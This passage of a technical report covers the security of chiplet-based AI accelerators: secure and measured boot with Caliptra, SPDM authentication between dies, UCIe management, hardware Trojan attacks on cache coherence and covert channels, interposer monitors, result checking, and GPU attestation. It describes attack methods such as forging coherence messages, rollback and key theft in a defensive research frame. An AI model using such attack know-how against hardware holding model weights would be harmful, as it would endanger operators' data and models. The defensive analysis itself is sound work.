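DICE alone lets altered firmware run, but with the wrong keys, which somebody has to notice. Engineers call this approach measured boot. In secure boot, the die checks a signature on the firmware and refuses to start it if the check fails. This acts immediately but accepts any firmware with a valid signature, including an old version with known flaws, so the two methods work best together.

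Caliptra does both. Its controller is among the first to wake when the chip gets power, and it starts from read-only code that nobody can change. In the full version of the design, start-up continues in this order:

1. The read-only code checks, measures and starts Caliptra's own firmware.
2. Caliptra checks and measures a signed list of the chip's other firmware.
3. It checks the firmware of the chip's control processor and lets that processor start.
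4. The control processor fetches everything else and asks Caliptra to approve each piece.

Both the chip's vendor and its owner sign Caliptra's firmware. If a chip stores a hash of the owner's key in fuses, Caliptra refuses firmware that lacks that owner's signature. A chip may also load other code before Caliptra's firmware is running. According to CHIPS Alliance, the read-only code can hold at most eight of these early measurements, and a chip that needs more must switch off attestation until its next full restart, because an incomplete record would be misleading.

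In a package with several dies, one die usually has to start first and bring up the rest. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) calls it the anchor die. It finds the other chiplets, delivers their firmware and measures them.

### One die questions another

The anchor die also needs to verify that each neighbour is the one its maker put there. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a shared protocol for doing this. DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, designed it for devices in general, and the UCIe tutorial includes it among the tools for managing chiplets. A compute die could check an input/output die as follows, using the messages in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2023).

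| Stage | What the dies do |
|---|---|
| Version | The compute die asks which versions, features and algorithms the other die supports, and they settle on a set |
| Certificates | The input/output die sends its certificate chain, and the compute die checks that it leads back to an approved maker |
| Challenge | The compute die sends a fresh random number, and the other die signs it along with the messages exchanged so far |
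| Measurements | The input/output die sends signed measurements of its firmware, and the compute die compares them with approved values |
| Session key | The dies exchange fresh public values, from which each computes the same secret key for later messages |

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. Signing the earlier messages also stops an attacker from editing the opening exchange so that the dies choose a weak algorithm. If someone did edit it, the two dies would have different records of the messages, and the signature would not match.

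A circuit on the wires could let the exchange pass untouched and tamper with the traffic afterwards. The dies can detect this tampering if they use the session key to encrypt and authenticate that traffic. The exchange above proves only the input/output die's identity, but SPDM also has messages that let it check the compute die. The dies should probably use them, since a hostile compute die could do at least as much harm.

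DMTF's *SPDM Specification* leaves policy decisions, such as what to do when a check fails, to the user. A package maker could stop the whole accelerator, run it without the suspect die, or record the failure and keep running, which would defeat the purpose of the check if nobody reads the record.

Version 1.4 of SPDM, from May 2025, added signature and key-exchange algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. In March 2026 DMTF (2026) announced that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted version 1.3.1. Data-centre operators also want to issue their own device certificates, independent of the maker's. CHIPS Alliance (2026) expects SPDM 1.5 to support this, which would replace the different methods vendors now use.

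### What UCIe specifies and what it leaves out

UCIe began as a standard for moving data between dies, and its early versions did little to manage the dies themselves. Version 2.0 added a management network that runs through the package. According to Das Sharma's *UCIe 2.0 Specification*, one element acts as the network's management director and root of trust. The director can discover the other chiplets, load their firmware, collect error reports and run tests. Management messages can share the main data wires or use a slow, 800-megabit-per-second side channel that needs only four connections.

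Version 3.0, announced in August 2025, mainly doubled the data rate. It also standardised how chiplets load firmware early in start-up, gave urgent messages priority, and added a fast signal for slowing or shutting down the whole package, as TMCnet (2025) reports. The shutdown signal uses a type of shared wire that any connected circuit can normally activate. A malicious die could presumably use it to stop the accelerator, but that risk is reasonable because the signal can prevent a fire.

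All of this management is optional in UCIe 2.0. It is also optional in 3.0, so that companies can implement only what they need, according to DQIndia's *UCIe Consortium intros 3.0 spec with 64 GT/s performance and enhanced manageability*. A chiplet can therefore comply with UCIe and have no root of trust, so a buyer should ask which management and security features it implements.

The 2023 tutorial was stricter. It called for a full root of trust in the anchor die, a smaller one in every other chiplet, and encryption of any secret key sent between dies. It also warned that removing the package lid exposes the connections between dies, and that an attacker who knows exactly where they run can disturb them more easily with electromagnetic pulses.

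Most of these checks don't cover HBM. The stacks normally connect through their own memory interface instead of UCIe, so the parts that accelerator makers buy from outside firms are also the hardest to check. The compute die can encrypt data before storing it, which limits what a compromised stack could read, but encryption adds work to the busiest connection in the package.

### The price of encrypting a link

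The amount of circuitry needed to encrypt a link depends mostly on how much data the link carries. A fast circuit for AES, the standard cipher, handles 16 bytes per clock cycle, or 16 gigabytes per second at 1 GHz. Das Sharma describes a small UCIe link that carries 32 gigabytes per second in each direction. Each direction would need two such circuits at each end. A link carrying 5 terabytes per second would need more than 300. Encryption therefore takes little area and power for management messages and slow connections, but a noticeable amount between large compute dies.

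A good design can keep the encryption delay small. AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds, so a circuit that performs one round per cycle at 1 GHz takes 14 nanoseconds. In a common mode of operation, the sender can do this work before the data arrive, then combine the result with the data almost instantly.

Checking for tampering causes a delay that is harder to hide. The sender attaches a tag to each group of data, and the receiver can't be sure of the data until the tag arrives. With a 12-byte tag for every 256 bytes, tags add about 4.7% to the traffic, and the receiver on the 32-gigabyte-per-second link waits 8 nanoseconds for each group. One tag per 2,048 bytes adds only 0.6%, but the wait grows to 64 nanoseconds. The receiver could use the data before checking it, at the risk of acting on data that has been tampered with.

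The keys also have to reach the encryption circuits without leaking. Engineers from Marvell and Altera are extending Caliptra to supply keys to a chip's links, memory and accelerators, and to encrypt the keys on the way. They planned to present a first complete specification in October 2026.

Encrypting the link between two dies protects only against an attacker tapping the wires. A malicious die at either end has the key and can read everything the other die sends it.

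### Caliptra and the limits of open designs

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022 so that makers of data-centre chips would not each have to design a root of trust in secret. Anyone can read, use or contribute to the design. The four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025).

The newest version listed in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* is 2.1, which Microsoft presented in October 2025. Version 1.0 handled identity and measurement. The 2.x versions can also manage firmware updates and recovery for the rest of the chip, and they support signatures meant to resist quantum computers. Work on 2.2, including more thorough testing of the design's building blocks, was under way in 2026.

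According to the specification, Caliptra occupies about 0.25 square millimetres, which is 0.03% of an 800-square-millimetre compute die but would be 5% of a 5-square-millimetre chiplet. Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, a post for Microsoft, counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete version, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. At 400 MHz, Caliptra starts and generates its certificate chain in less than 200 milliseconds.

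According to CHIPS Alliance, AMD has committed to using Caliptra in its server chips, and Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in the cloud chips they design for themselves. Caliptra is also meant for data-centre GPUs and other accelerators. CHIPS Alliance's list of users doesn't name products, so a buyer can't tell from it whether a particular accelerator contains Caliptra.

Because Caliptra's code is public, outsiders can look for mistakes and check one another's findings, which they couldn't do with a proprietary design. In May 2026, Caspia Technologies (2026) said it had found 10 critical problems and more than 50 high-priority ones in Caliptra's more than 300,000 lines of design code. It gave details of only one type, in which a brief electrical disturbance might push a control circuit into a protected state. Caspia was advertising software that looks for such problems, and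 a warning from an analysis tool isn't necessarily an exploitable weakness. Microsoft says that outside firms have formally verified each release.

Publishing code doesn't prove that a manufactured die matches it. Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for the Ibex core that would not have been visible in the core's public code. CHIPS Alliance explicitly leaves out the work of fitting Caliptra into a factory's process, protecting its physical layout, and testing and initialising the finished chip. A company could also connect a sound copy of Caliptra incorrectly, for example by sending it a false signal about whether debugging is on.

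Querying the die over SPDM doesn't help either, because an altered die could keep its genuine secret and respond correctly to every request. Someone has to compare the silicon with the layout, which is difficult because the newest chips are hard to image. The open design makes that comparison easier, because an inspector knows what the source of this small, critical part should be.

### One root, many roots or none in charge

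A package maker has to choose which die makes the final decision about the others. The simplest arrangement is a single security chiplet that holds the approved lists and checks every neighbouring die. This keeps the rules consistent and leaves only one complicated root of trust to design and inspect. But if an attacker compromises that chiplet, every other check fails too. The chiplet can also do little to verify a die that has no protected secret to prove its identity.

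Putting a complete root of trust in every die removes the dependence on one chiplet, but dies from different vendors may then accept different certificates or follow different debugging rules. The extra area is also harder to justify on small, cheap chiplets.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, Rambus recommends combining one main security chiplet that sets policy with a lightweight root of trust in each of the others. Rambus has a commercial interest in this design because it sells a product for each role, but the design closely matches the UCIe tutorial's recommendations. It also seems sensible for an accelerator whose logic dies all come from one designer, since customers already have to trust that designer.

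Authentication is harder in a market with many vendors, because a vendor may not want a competitor's chiplet in charge. *InterPUF* (Tashdid et al., January 2026) is designed for this case. It builds the PUF into a reconfigurable interposer, whose wiring can change after manufacture. A signal races along two routes of equal length through the interposer, and many such races produce a 256-bit value that identifies the interposer. At enrolment, each chiplet hashes its own identity together with this value, and the interposer stores the hash.

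Later, the interposer and the chiplet check whether the chiplet's identity reproduces the stored hash. They use a two-party computation, a protocol in which each side supplies a secret and learns only the agreed result. The interposer also checks its own wiring by racing two routes against each other. It speeds up the losing route one switch at a time until that route wins, and records how many switches this took. A circuit hidden on a route would add delay and change that number.

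| Part of InterPUF | Area | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUF and routing in the interposer | 0.05–0.23% | 0.005–0.072% | About 2 ns |
| Hashing circuit in each chiplet | 0.48–2.02% | 0.13–1.83% | Under 32 ns |
| Two-party computation | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | 5,000–30,000 ns |

The paper's summary reports 0.23% extra area and a delay of tens of nanoseconds, but omits the rows with higher overheads. Even so, a 30-microsecond delay at start-up is negligible. InterPUF's percentages are relative to five small open-source designs of 0.35 to 1.5 square millimetres, so they would be much lower for a large accelerator die. Tashdid and colleagues call the hashing circuit "chiplet encryption", but its overhead is a poor guide to that of encrypting a fast link.

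The evidence for the PUF comes from simulations of five chips. Repeated readings agreed 98.2% of the time. A simple linear model trained on 8,000 challenges and their answers predicted new answers with 46.7% accuracy, no better than guessing. This result is encouraging, but the test is weak because the simulated PUF combines several races into each bit, which a linear model is badly suited to predict.

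InterPUF is also less distributed than its description suggests. Tashdid and colleagues criticise rival schemes for relying on a central point, yet their controller sits in the interposer and makes the decision about every chiplet. The interposer's maker therefore has much of the power that the scheme was supposed to spread. The team also assumes that enrolment is honest and that participants follow the protocol, and it excludes chiplets that contain a Trojan from the start. Most interposers today have fixed wiring, so the design couldn't go into a current accelerator.

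For now, the most practical choice is to combine one main root of trust with several small ones. InterPUF addresses a real problem, but the market it is meant for barely exists.

### How these checks fail

Theft of the maker's signing key is probably the most damaging failure, because the thief can sign hostile firmware that every die of that model will accept. The weak hash in AMD's microcode check had a similar effect without any theft. Caliptra's second signature helps because a thief would also need the owner's key. Measurements also help, since hostile firmware has a different hash even when its signature is valid.

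Neither defence works if the thief steals the key that certifies new dies. The thief can then build a fake die with a genuine-looking certificate and program it to report whatever measurements the other dies expect.

In a rollback attack, the attacker installs an old firmware version with a known hole, and the die accepts it because the maker's signature is still valid. DICE makes this slightly worse in one respect, because the old firmware gets its old secrets back, including any that leaked. The remedy is a minimum version number stored in fuses, which the die raises after an important fix so that it will refuse anything older. Operators may hesitate to use this, since they can't go back if the new version is faulty. Caliptra's release list still shows a security version of zero for every release, which suggests that the project has not yet needed to block an old one.

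Engineers need debug ports to read a die's internal state during testing, but a port left open gives an attacker the same view. Under the DICE standard, the die must hide its secret whenever debugging is on. Caliptra includes the debug state in its key calculation, so a die in debug mode has different keys. DMTF advises against trusting a device whose debug mode could expose or change its keys. All of these rules depend on a signal that correctly reports the die's state, and CHIPS Alliance lists that signal among the things an attacker might change with a well-timed electrical glitch.

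UCIe 2.0 makes securing debug access more important, because its management network can carry test and debug traffic to dies that have no external pins. Engineers need this access, but one badly protected port could now expose several dies.

A package is also only as safe as the weakest die that handles important data. An input/output die with a genuine certificate and current firmware can pass every check at start-up and still have a bug in the code that reads network packets. An attacker who sends a malformed packet could use that bug to take control of the die and read the data that the compute dies send through it, even over a properly encrypted link. The measurements would still match, because they describe the firmware that the die started with.

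## Containing a malicious chiplet while the system runs

A chiplet that contains a Trojan can pass every identity check and hold valid keys for its encrypted links. If inspection before assembly also misses the Trojan, the defender can still limit what the chiplet does to the rest of the package.

Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, Texas A&M University and several partner institutions have worked on containing malicious chiplets since at least 2019. They treat every chiplet as potentially hostile and put trusted circuits in the interposer, which carries the messages between chiplets.

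### What a bad chiplet can do to its neighbours

The chiplets in a package share a network and often some memory. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) covers the first four attacks in this table, and Williams and colleagues add the last.

| Attack | What the malicious chiplet does | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Watches messages meant for other chiplets | Learns which data its neighbours use, or the data itself |
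| Impersonation | Puts another chiplet's identity on its own messages | Gets data or control that belongs to the other chiplet |
| Alteration | Changes a message, for example from a request to read into a request to write | Corrupts data or leaves chiplets with conflicting copies |
| Diversion | Sends data or replies to the wrong chiplet | Passes data to an accomplice or makes the system hang |
| Timing | Measures how long its own requests take | Infers when and how heavily its neighbours use memory |

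A malicious chiplet can carry out a timing attack using only messages it is allowed to send. Messages from different chiplets compete for the same wires, so a slow reply suggests that another chiplet is busy. Delays leaked information between partitions of Nvidia's GH200 in much the same way.

A Trojan can do more if a program on another chiplet cooperates with it. In the simulation by Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, an ordinary program on a clean chiplet encoded a secret in the pattern of its legal memory requests, and a Trojan in another chiplet read the pattern. This covert channel carried about 4.2 million bits per second while using 0.013% of the network's capacity, so an operator watching for unusual load would be unlikely to notice it. At that rate, sending 100 GB of weights would take a little over two days, compared with about three years for the channel between GPU partitions. The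 Trojan would still need a way to get the data out of the package.

### Why memory permissions don't stop coherence abuse

Each processor core keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small memory close to the core. If several cores have copies of the same data, one could change its copy and leave the others with an old value. A cache-coherence protocol prevents this. Before a core writes to a piece of data, it must become the sole owner, and the other cores must discard their copies. A directory records which core owns each piece of data. In some protocols, including one that many AMD processors use, the directory broadcasts certain requests to every core.

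When a program requests an address, its core checks the operating system's page permissions and refuses the request if the program has no right to that page. The core sends coherence messages only after approving the access, and the directory does not repeat the check. A Trojan inside the circuit that sends those messages can therefore request any address in the system's memory. No program has executed a forbidden instruction, so the operating system and any security software have no error to respond to.

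Chacon, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems*, used this gap for what they call a forging attack, in which the memory system treats the compromised chiplet as the rightful owner of a neighbour's data and accepts a false value from it. They simulated a processor with eight chiplets of eight cores each. The victim program filled an array with ones and zeros and then read it back to sum the values. The first entry should have been 1, but the program read 5.

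The compromised chiplet had no permission to use that memory and was not on the route between the victim and the memory. Every message it sent was valid under the protocol. Most earlier attacks on networks inside chips required the Trojan to intercept passing packets. This one did not, so it is harder to prevent by placing the chiplets carefully. But the demonstration was limited, because the researchers gave the Trojan its target address in advance, whereas a real one would have to find data worth changing by watching the traffic. They expect the attack to work with other coherence protocols but simulated only one.

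### What this could mean for model weights

The simulated processors were CPUs, so any consequence for AI models is a projection. Knechtel and colleagues argue that running a language model requires moving large amounts of weight data in highly predictable patterns, which a malicious chiplet from an outside vendor might use to reconstruct the model's architecture or steal its weights. They call the security of accelerators with chiplets from several vendors a critical gap that researchers have not addressed.

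Reconstructing a model's architecture is probably more realistic than stealing its weights. On the GH200, delays alone revealed which of several language models a neighbour was running. The Trojan in the covert-channel experiment had access to the addresses of write requests, not the data, and a model's weights don't change while it answers prompts. To steal the weights, an attacker would need to read them and then move hundreds of gigabytes out of the package. An input/output die is best placed to do this because it already handles traffic to the outside.

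Corrupting the weights may be easier than stealing them. GPUHammer ruined models with a single flipped bit, but it needed a weak memory cell in the right place. A forged write could put a chosen value at a chosen address. The attack would require an accelerator whose dies share memory through a coherence protocol, and the forging experiment doesn't show that it would work on any particular product.

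### Trusted wiring under untrusted chiplets

An active interposer contains logic, so it can block messages. The published designs use old 65- and 90-nanometre processes that a trusted plant could offer, and the buyer can still buy fast chiplets from any supplier. Final assembly must also take place at a trusted site.

This is a form of split manufacturing, in which no single untrusted factory makes the whole product. Even a passive interposer makes it harder for a chiplet foundry to choose a target for a Trojan, because it hides how the chiplets connect. That protection depends on keeping the connections secret, which can fail. The reference list of Williams and colleagues includes papers that use machine learning to attack split manufacturing, co-written by Knechtel and Sinanoglu, who also helped develop the interposer defences. Secrecy also gives little protection to a standard chiplet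 sold to many customers, because its maker has to publish what each connection does. An active interposer can block a message even if the attacker knows the whole design.

The main alternative is the security chiplet that Rambus and others recommend. Williams and colleagues object that an untrusted factory might make that chiplet too, and that it can supervise only the traffic that the network sends to it. A designer could solve both problems by having the chiplet made at a trusted factory and routing every message through it. But Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* that this routing would slow down the whole package.

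Putting the network in trusted silicon stops some attacks before any rule is applied. The interposer labels each message by the physical port where it arrived, so a chiplet cannot impersonate another. It also delivers ordinary messages only to their destination, so other chiplets cannot read or alter them.

### A request that passes and one that doesn't

A chiplet could still make an improper request under its own identity. To catch such requests, Nabeel and colleagues added transaction monitors, which compare each memory request with a list of rules. Each rule specifies a core, a range of addresses and the kind of access allowed. If no rule covers a request, the monitor blocks it.

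*2.5D Root of Trust: Secure System-Level Integration of Untrusted Chiplets* (2020) refines the design. The monitor takes the same time whether it allows or blocks a request, and it returns the same error for a protected address as for an unused one. A malicious chiplet therefore can't map its neighbours' memory by trying addresses and watching the replies. A small trusted processor in the interposer writes the monitor's rules, and the chiplets can't change them.

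In *Design Flow for Active Interposer-Based 2.5D ICs*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated two requests from core 2 of a 64-core design.

In the first case, core 2 sends a request to read from shared memory. The interposer holds the request in a queue and checks the core's number, the address and the type of access against the rules. The rules allow the read, so the interposer passes the request to the network. The check takes four clock cycles, or 20 nanoseconds at the interposer's target speed of 200 MHz.

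In the second case, core 2 tries to write data into a memory region it may read but not change. The monitor finds the rule, rejects the request and empties the queue, so no part of the write reaches the memory. The monitor also returns an error to the core and alerts the trusted computer that manages the rules. This takes one cycle longer than the read.

The monitors can also check for specific data. An operator can register a secret, such as an encryption key, and forbid a core from writing it to shared memory. This should catch a bug that copies the key by accident. It is a much weaker defence against a deliberate Trojan, which could invert every bit of the key before writing it to avoid a match.

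### Two checkers for coherence messages

Transaction monitors check plain reads and writes but have no rules for coherence messages, so they would not stop the forging attack. Chacon, Mandal and colleagues therefore designed coherence message checkers for the interposer. They divided memory into 64 regions and gave each chiplet a two-bit permission for each region: 00 for no access, 01 for read-only access and 11 for reading and writing.

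One kind of checker sits where each chiplet connects to the interposer. For each message, it confirms that the sender's number belongs to that chiplet, that the protocol allows this type of message, and that the chiplet has permission for the memory region the message refers to. Suppose chiplets 0 and 1 share a region, so each has permission 11 there and all the others have 00. If chiplet 0 requests ownership of data in that region, the checker allows it. If chiplet 7 sends the same request, as it would have to in a forging attack, the checker blocks it and the whole system stops.

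The other kind of checker sits next to the memory controllers and guards against eavesdropping. When the directory announces a request to every core, this checker withholds the announcement from chiplets that have no access to the memory region and sends the requester a reply that they have no copy. The reply is always correct because a chiplet without access can't hold a copy. In the simulation, the covert channel's receiving Trojan no longer received any of the sending Trojan's requests.

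Stopping the whole system protects the data, but it gives a Trojan an easy way to shut down the accelerator. The designers of the checkers considered isolating only the offending chiplet but concluded that this would require major changes to the coherence protocol, since other chiplets might wait forever for its replies. For most owners, an accelerator that stops is a smaller problem than one that silently corrupts a model. But repeated stops might be enough for an attacker who wanted to delay a long training run.

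The permission tables take up only 1.5 KB for all 12 copies in the simulated system because the regions are large, each covering 64 MB of a 4 GB memory. With the same 64 regions, an accelerator with 288 GB of memory would have regions of 4.5 GB, and two chiplets with data in the same region would have no protection from each other there. Adding regions would solve this but make the tables bigger and possibly slower.

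### What the protection costs

The published overheads come from four studies. "Delay" in this table means the time a signal takes to travel the slowest path, which limits the clock speed.

| Study | System | Protection | Cost compared with the same design without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabeel and colleagues, 2019 | 64 small Arm cores, 65 nm interposer | Transaction monitors | 14.1% more power, 20.2% more delay |
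| Nabeel and colleagues, 2020 | 64 small Arm cores, 90 nm interposer | Transaction monitors | 12.95% more power, 1.13% more delay |
| Park and colleagues | 64 RISC-V cores, 65 nm interposer | Transaction monitors | 1.17% more power |
| Chacon and colleagues, 2021 | 64 RISC-V cores, simulated | Coherence checkers | About 4% slower on average |

The monitors' overhead looks high in the first two rows largely because the Arm cores are so small. It would be a smaller share of a bigger processor. When Nabeel and colleagues increased the number of rules of each type per monitor from 16 to 128, most of the overheads roughly doubled each time the number of rules doubled.

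The 4% figure is an average over programs from SPEC 2006, a standard set of CPU benchmarks, run one at a time. Programs whose data was mostly in the cache hardly slowed down, since they seldom sent messages across the interposer. The speech-recognition program sphinx3 lost about 27% of its performance. About 68% of its lookups in the second-level cache failed, and each failure sent another message through the checkers. Larger buffers in the network reduced the average loss to about 2% and helped sphinx3 considerably.

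When Chacon and colleagues ran two programs at once, the protected system ranged from 5% slower to 6% faster than the unprotected one. It was sometimes faster because the checkers at the memory controllers removed announcements that the other chiplets didn't need. The final version of the paper, *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-based Chiplet Systems* (2024), also reports a performance loss of about 4% and finds that the loss shrinks as the system and its memory grow.

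Surprisingly, Park and colleagues found that a secured active interposer used 18.5% less silicon area and 3.2% less power than an unsecured passive one. The area figure describes the interposer's outline, which shrank from 10.8 × 10.8 to 8.8 × 10.8 millimetres. The power figure covers only the interposer, whose power fell from 172.8 to 167.2 milliwatts, while the current drawn by the whole system fell by less than 1%. The 2026 surveys by Williams and colleagues and by Knechtel and colleagues both present the two figures as reductions for the total system, which is wrong for power.

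Both savings came from the active interposer, not the security logic. The passive design needed one separate chiplet for the network and four for regulating voltage. Moving all five into the interposer left fewer chiplets to place on top, so the interposer could be smaller. Active circuits also boost signals along the way, which uses less power than driving them down long plain wires. Without security logic, the active interposer would have used 66.7 milliwatts. The monitors and their supporting circuits multiplied its power by 2.5 and its number of logic cells by 3.6. For a company that has already decided on an active interposer, security therefore adds a small amount of power use, at 1.17% of system power.

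Even with the security logic, cells filled only 2.68% of the interposer's area. A defect in an empty part of the silicon usually does no harm, so Park and colleagues expect about the same yield as for a passive interposer.

The area and power figures came from a layout without coherence checkers, and the slowdown came from a separate simulation with different caches, so together they don't show that a protected system is 4% slower but smaller and uses less power. None of the four studies tested a manufactured chip, but the basic construction is feasible. Park and colleagues describe a working 96-core prototype from the French institute CEA-Leti, with six 28-nanometre chiplets on an active 65-nanometre interposer.

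### Would it keep up with an AI accelerator?

The SPEC programs are a poor guide to AI work. A large model's weights don't fit in a cache, so an accelerator keeps fetching them from memory, which makes it more like sphinx3 than the average program. But accelerators start many requests before the first one returns, so delay slows them much less than it slows a CPU core. The checkers would have to handle a huge number of requests per second, and the CPU simulation didn't test that.

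The simulated interposer's links were 64 or 128 bits wide and ran at 250 MHz, so each carried 2 or 4 gigabytes per second. A link between large compute dies might carry 5 terabytes per second. If each request moved 64 bytes, as in the simulation, that link would need about 78 billion checks per second, or more than 300 checkers working in parallel at 250 MHz. Checking larger blocks would require fewer checks. An accelerator designer could probably accommodate the extra checkers, but the 4% figure might not hold.

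The layout by Park and colleagues also avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is monitoring the busiest traffic. Traffic between the cores and their second-level caches ran over direct wires that bypassed the monitors, and only requests to external memory went through the slower, monitored network. In an accelerator, the busiest traffic is between the compute dies and the HBM. It is also the most important to check, so a similar bypass would leave the weights unprotected.

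Permissions are useful only if they differ between chiplets. In a GPU whose compute dies operate as a single device, each die may need to read and write all of the memory. Every entry in the table would then be 11, and the checkers could block only malformed messages and false identities. They would be more useful around an input/output die, which could be limited to a few buffers.

Existing products would also need a different layout. In AMD's MI455X, the dies that link the others are 3-nanometre chiplets from TSMC, which also makes the compute dies. AMD could add monitors to the linking dies, but the monitors would then come from the same foundry as the compute dies. Nabeel and colleagues had different customers in mind: government agencies that need a few large systems and can pay for trusted assembly. A chiplet market would probably require support for the UCIe standard, which Williams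 and colleagues leave to future work.

### Everything now depends on the interposer

With the interposer defence, buyers must completely trust one part, the interposer, instead of many parts they can't check. A Trojan in the interposer could read every message, assign false identities and bypass the rules. Vashistha and colleagues at the University of Florida, who are separate from the group that designed the monitors, also say that the interposer must be free of malicious changes.

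An interposer is mostly empty silicon and can be made with an old manufacturing process, so it is much easier to inspect than a modern compute die. The imaging tests by Puschner and colleagues missed changes only on the 28-nanometre chip. The interposer's designer should still avoid the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found. With these precautions, trusting one interposer seems considerably more reasonable than trusting a dozen dies from unknown sources.

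The software that sets the monitors' rules is less developed. Chacon, Mandal and colleagues assume a secure operating system on the interposer but leave its design to others, and Nabeel and colleagues postpone most of the management software. A bug in that software could create a rule that gives a malicious chiplet access to everything, and the monitors would enforce that rule.

People with laboratory equipment can also attack the interposer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Probing attacks against chiplets* describes a 2024 experiment in which Deric and colleagues aimed a laser at a programmable AMD chip made of chiplets. They found it easier to read the circuits that drive the interposer's wires than circuits deep inside a die. Sensors that detect a physical probe by the delay it adds were not sensitive enough to detect the laser, which changed the delay by less than a trillionth of a second.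 The monitors' designers exclude such attacks because they assume the machine is in a safe place, which is reasonable for a guarded data centre but not for a machine in transit.

Timing attacks also remain possible. Nabeel and colleagues did not design against them, but suggested that randomising message routes could help. Williams and colleagues conclude that the monitors and checkers succeed in "thwarting the full spectrum of identified threats", although their list of threats includes a chiplet that infers its neighbours' activity from delays. The checkers close the covert channel that relied on announcements, but they cannot stop a chiplet that only times its own permitted requests, because it sends nothing they would block.

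Both 2026 surveys mainly review their authors' own defences. They have three authors in common and contain the same error about power. They explain the idea well, but they aren't independent confirmation that it works.

### Wrong answers within the rules

A monitor checks where a chiplet reads and writes, not whether the data are correct, so a malicious memory stack could return altered weights to a die that is allowed to read them. Nabeel and colleagues propose storing a few check bits for each byte in a separate, trusted memory chiplet and checking the data against them on every read. Four check bits per byte would take 50% more memory. They left this scheme out of their prototype because the design library for their interposer's process had no memory blocks.

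Such codes are designed for accidental errors and use no secret key, although Williams and colleagues describe them as "cryptographic protections". Four check bits have only 16 possible values and a byte has 256, so a malicious memory could replace any byte with one of 15 others that have the same check bits. A tag computed with a secret key, like those that protect encrypted links, would prevent this.

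A compute die that returns wrong results is a harder problem. The die is allowed to write its results to memory, and access rules can't detect whether those results are correct. Nabeel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the same calculation on several cores and taking the majority answer, but they leave this for future work. Two copies are enough to detect a disagreement, but a majority requires at least three, which triples the computing. The copies should also run on dies of different designs, because identical dies could share the same Trojan.

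Monitors can protect a cross-check between cores from tampering. Nabeel and colleagues simulated two cores that ran the same calculation so that the system could compare their results. One core was malicious and tried to overwrite the other's result so that the two would match. The monitor blocked the write because only the honest core had access to that address.

Repeating a random sample of the work is cheaper than repeating everything. If the operator re-runs a fraction s of the requests on different hardware, and the Trojan has corrupted k answers, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

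1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

Spot-checking a random 1% of answers has about a 63% chance of catching at least one error if 100 answers are corrupted, and a 95% chance if 300 are. Spot checks are therefore good at finding a die that is wrong fairly often, but if a Trojan alters a single important answer, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it.

For matrix multiplication, which is most of what an AI accelerator does, a method called Freivalds' algorithm can check every result at low cost. Suppose the suspect die returns C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random column x of n zeros and ones and tests whether

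A(Bx) = Cx.

The two sides are always equal if C is correct, but they differ for at least half of the possible choices of x if C is wrong. Twenty independent tests will therefore miss an error at most about one time in a million. Each test needs about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way needs n³. When n is 4,096, all 20 tests together need about 1.5% as many multiplications as recomputing the product.

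Real accelerators complicate this because they round their results. The two sides therefore differ slightly even when the die has no Trojan, and a Trojan could keep its errors small enough to pass for rounding. The saving also shrinks when B has only a few columns, such as when a language model generates text for a few users at a time. The checker can avoid this loss by combining the fixed weights with secret random numbers in advance. The checker also has to run on hardware that the suspect die can't influence. Even 1.5% of a large accelerator's work would be far too much for a small processor in a 65-nanometre interposer, so an operator would probably have to use the host's CPU or an accelerator from another maker.

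## Verifying an accelerator remotely by attestation

A company that rents a GPU usually can't visit the building that houses it, let alone inspect the package. The company can instead request attestation reports from the machine and send nothing valuable until the reports pass a series of checks.

Suppose the company wants to run a secret model on a rented Nvidia H100. The weights are stored encrypted on the cloud provider's disks, and the company keeps the key on its own server. The company rents a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the provider's software can't read it. Intel's technology for this is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The provider attaches the GPU to that virtual machine. The company will send the key only if the CPU and the GPU are both genuine and correctly configured.

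### From a random number to the key

1. The company's server sends a new random number, or nonce, and both reports have to include it. The tool in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* uses 32 bytes. Without a nonce, a dishonest provider could record the reports of a healthy machine and replay them later from a compromised one.
2. The virtual machine collects one report from the CPU and another from the GPU. A CPU report alone would leave out the device that will hold the weights. A GPU report alone would leave out the software that feeds it, and Intel notes that a protected GPU relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in it and to manage the data flow.
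3. The company checks that each signature leads back through a chain of certificates to the chip's maker, using its own copy of the maker's root certificate. If it skipped this step, anyone could sign a false report with a home-made key.
4. It asks the makers whether they have revoked any of those certificates. Otherwise a device would still pass after its maker learned that its key had leaked. This request needs a nonce too, because an attacker could replay an old favourable answer, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists a field for checking it. The sample command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* turns off both the nonce and the check on the reply's signature, so nobody should copy it into a working system.
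5. It compares the measurements in both reports with published reference values and with the hash of its own virtual machine image. Without this comparison, a genuine machine could pass while running an altered image or old firmware with a known hole.
6. It confirms that confidential mode is on and debugging is off. An H100 in ordinary mode has the same genuine identity, but the host can read its memory. TDX and SEV-SNP also have debug settings that let the host read a virtual machine's memory. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a GPU in developer-tools mode can show up as a mismatch in the measurements.
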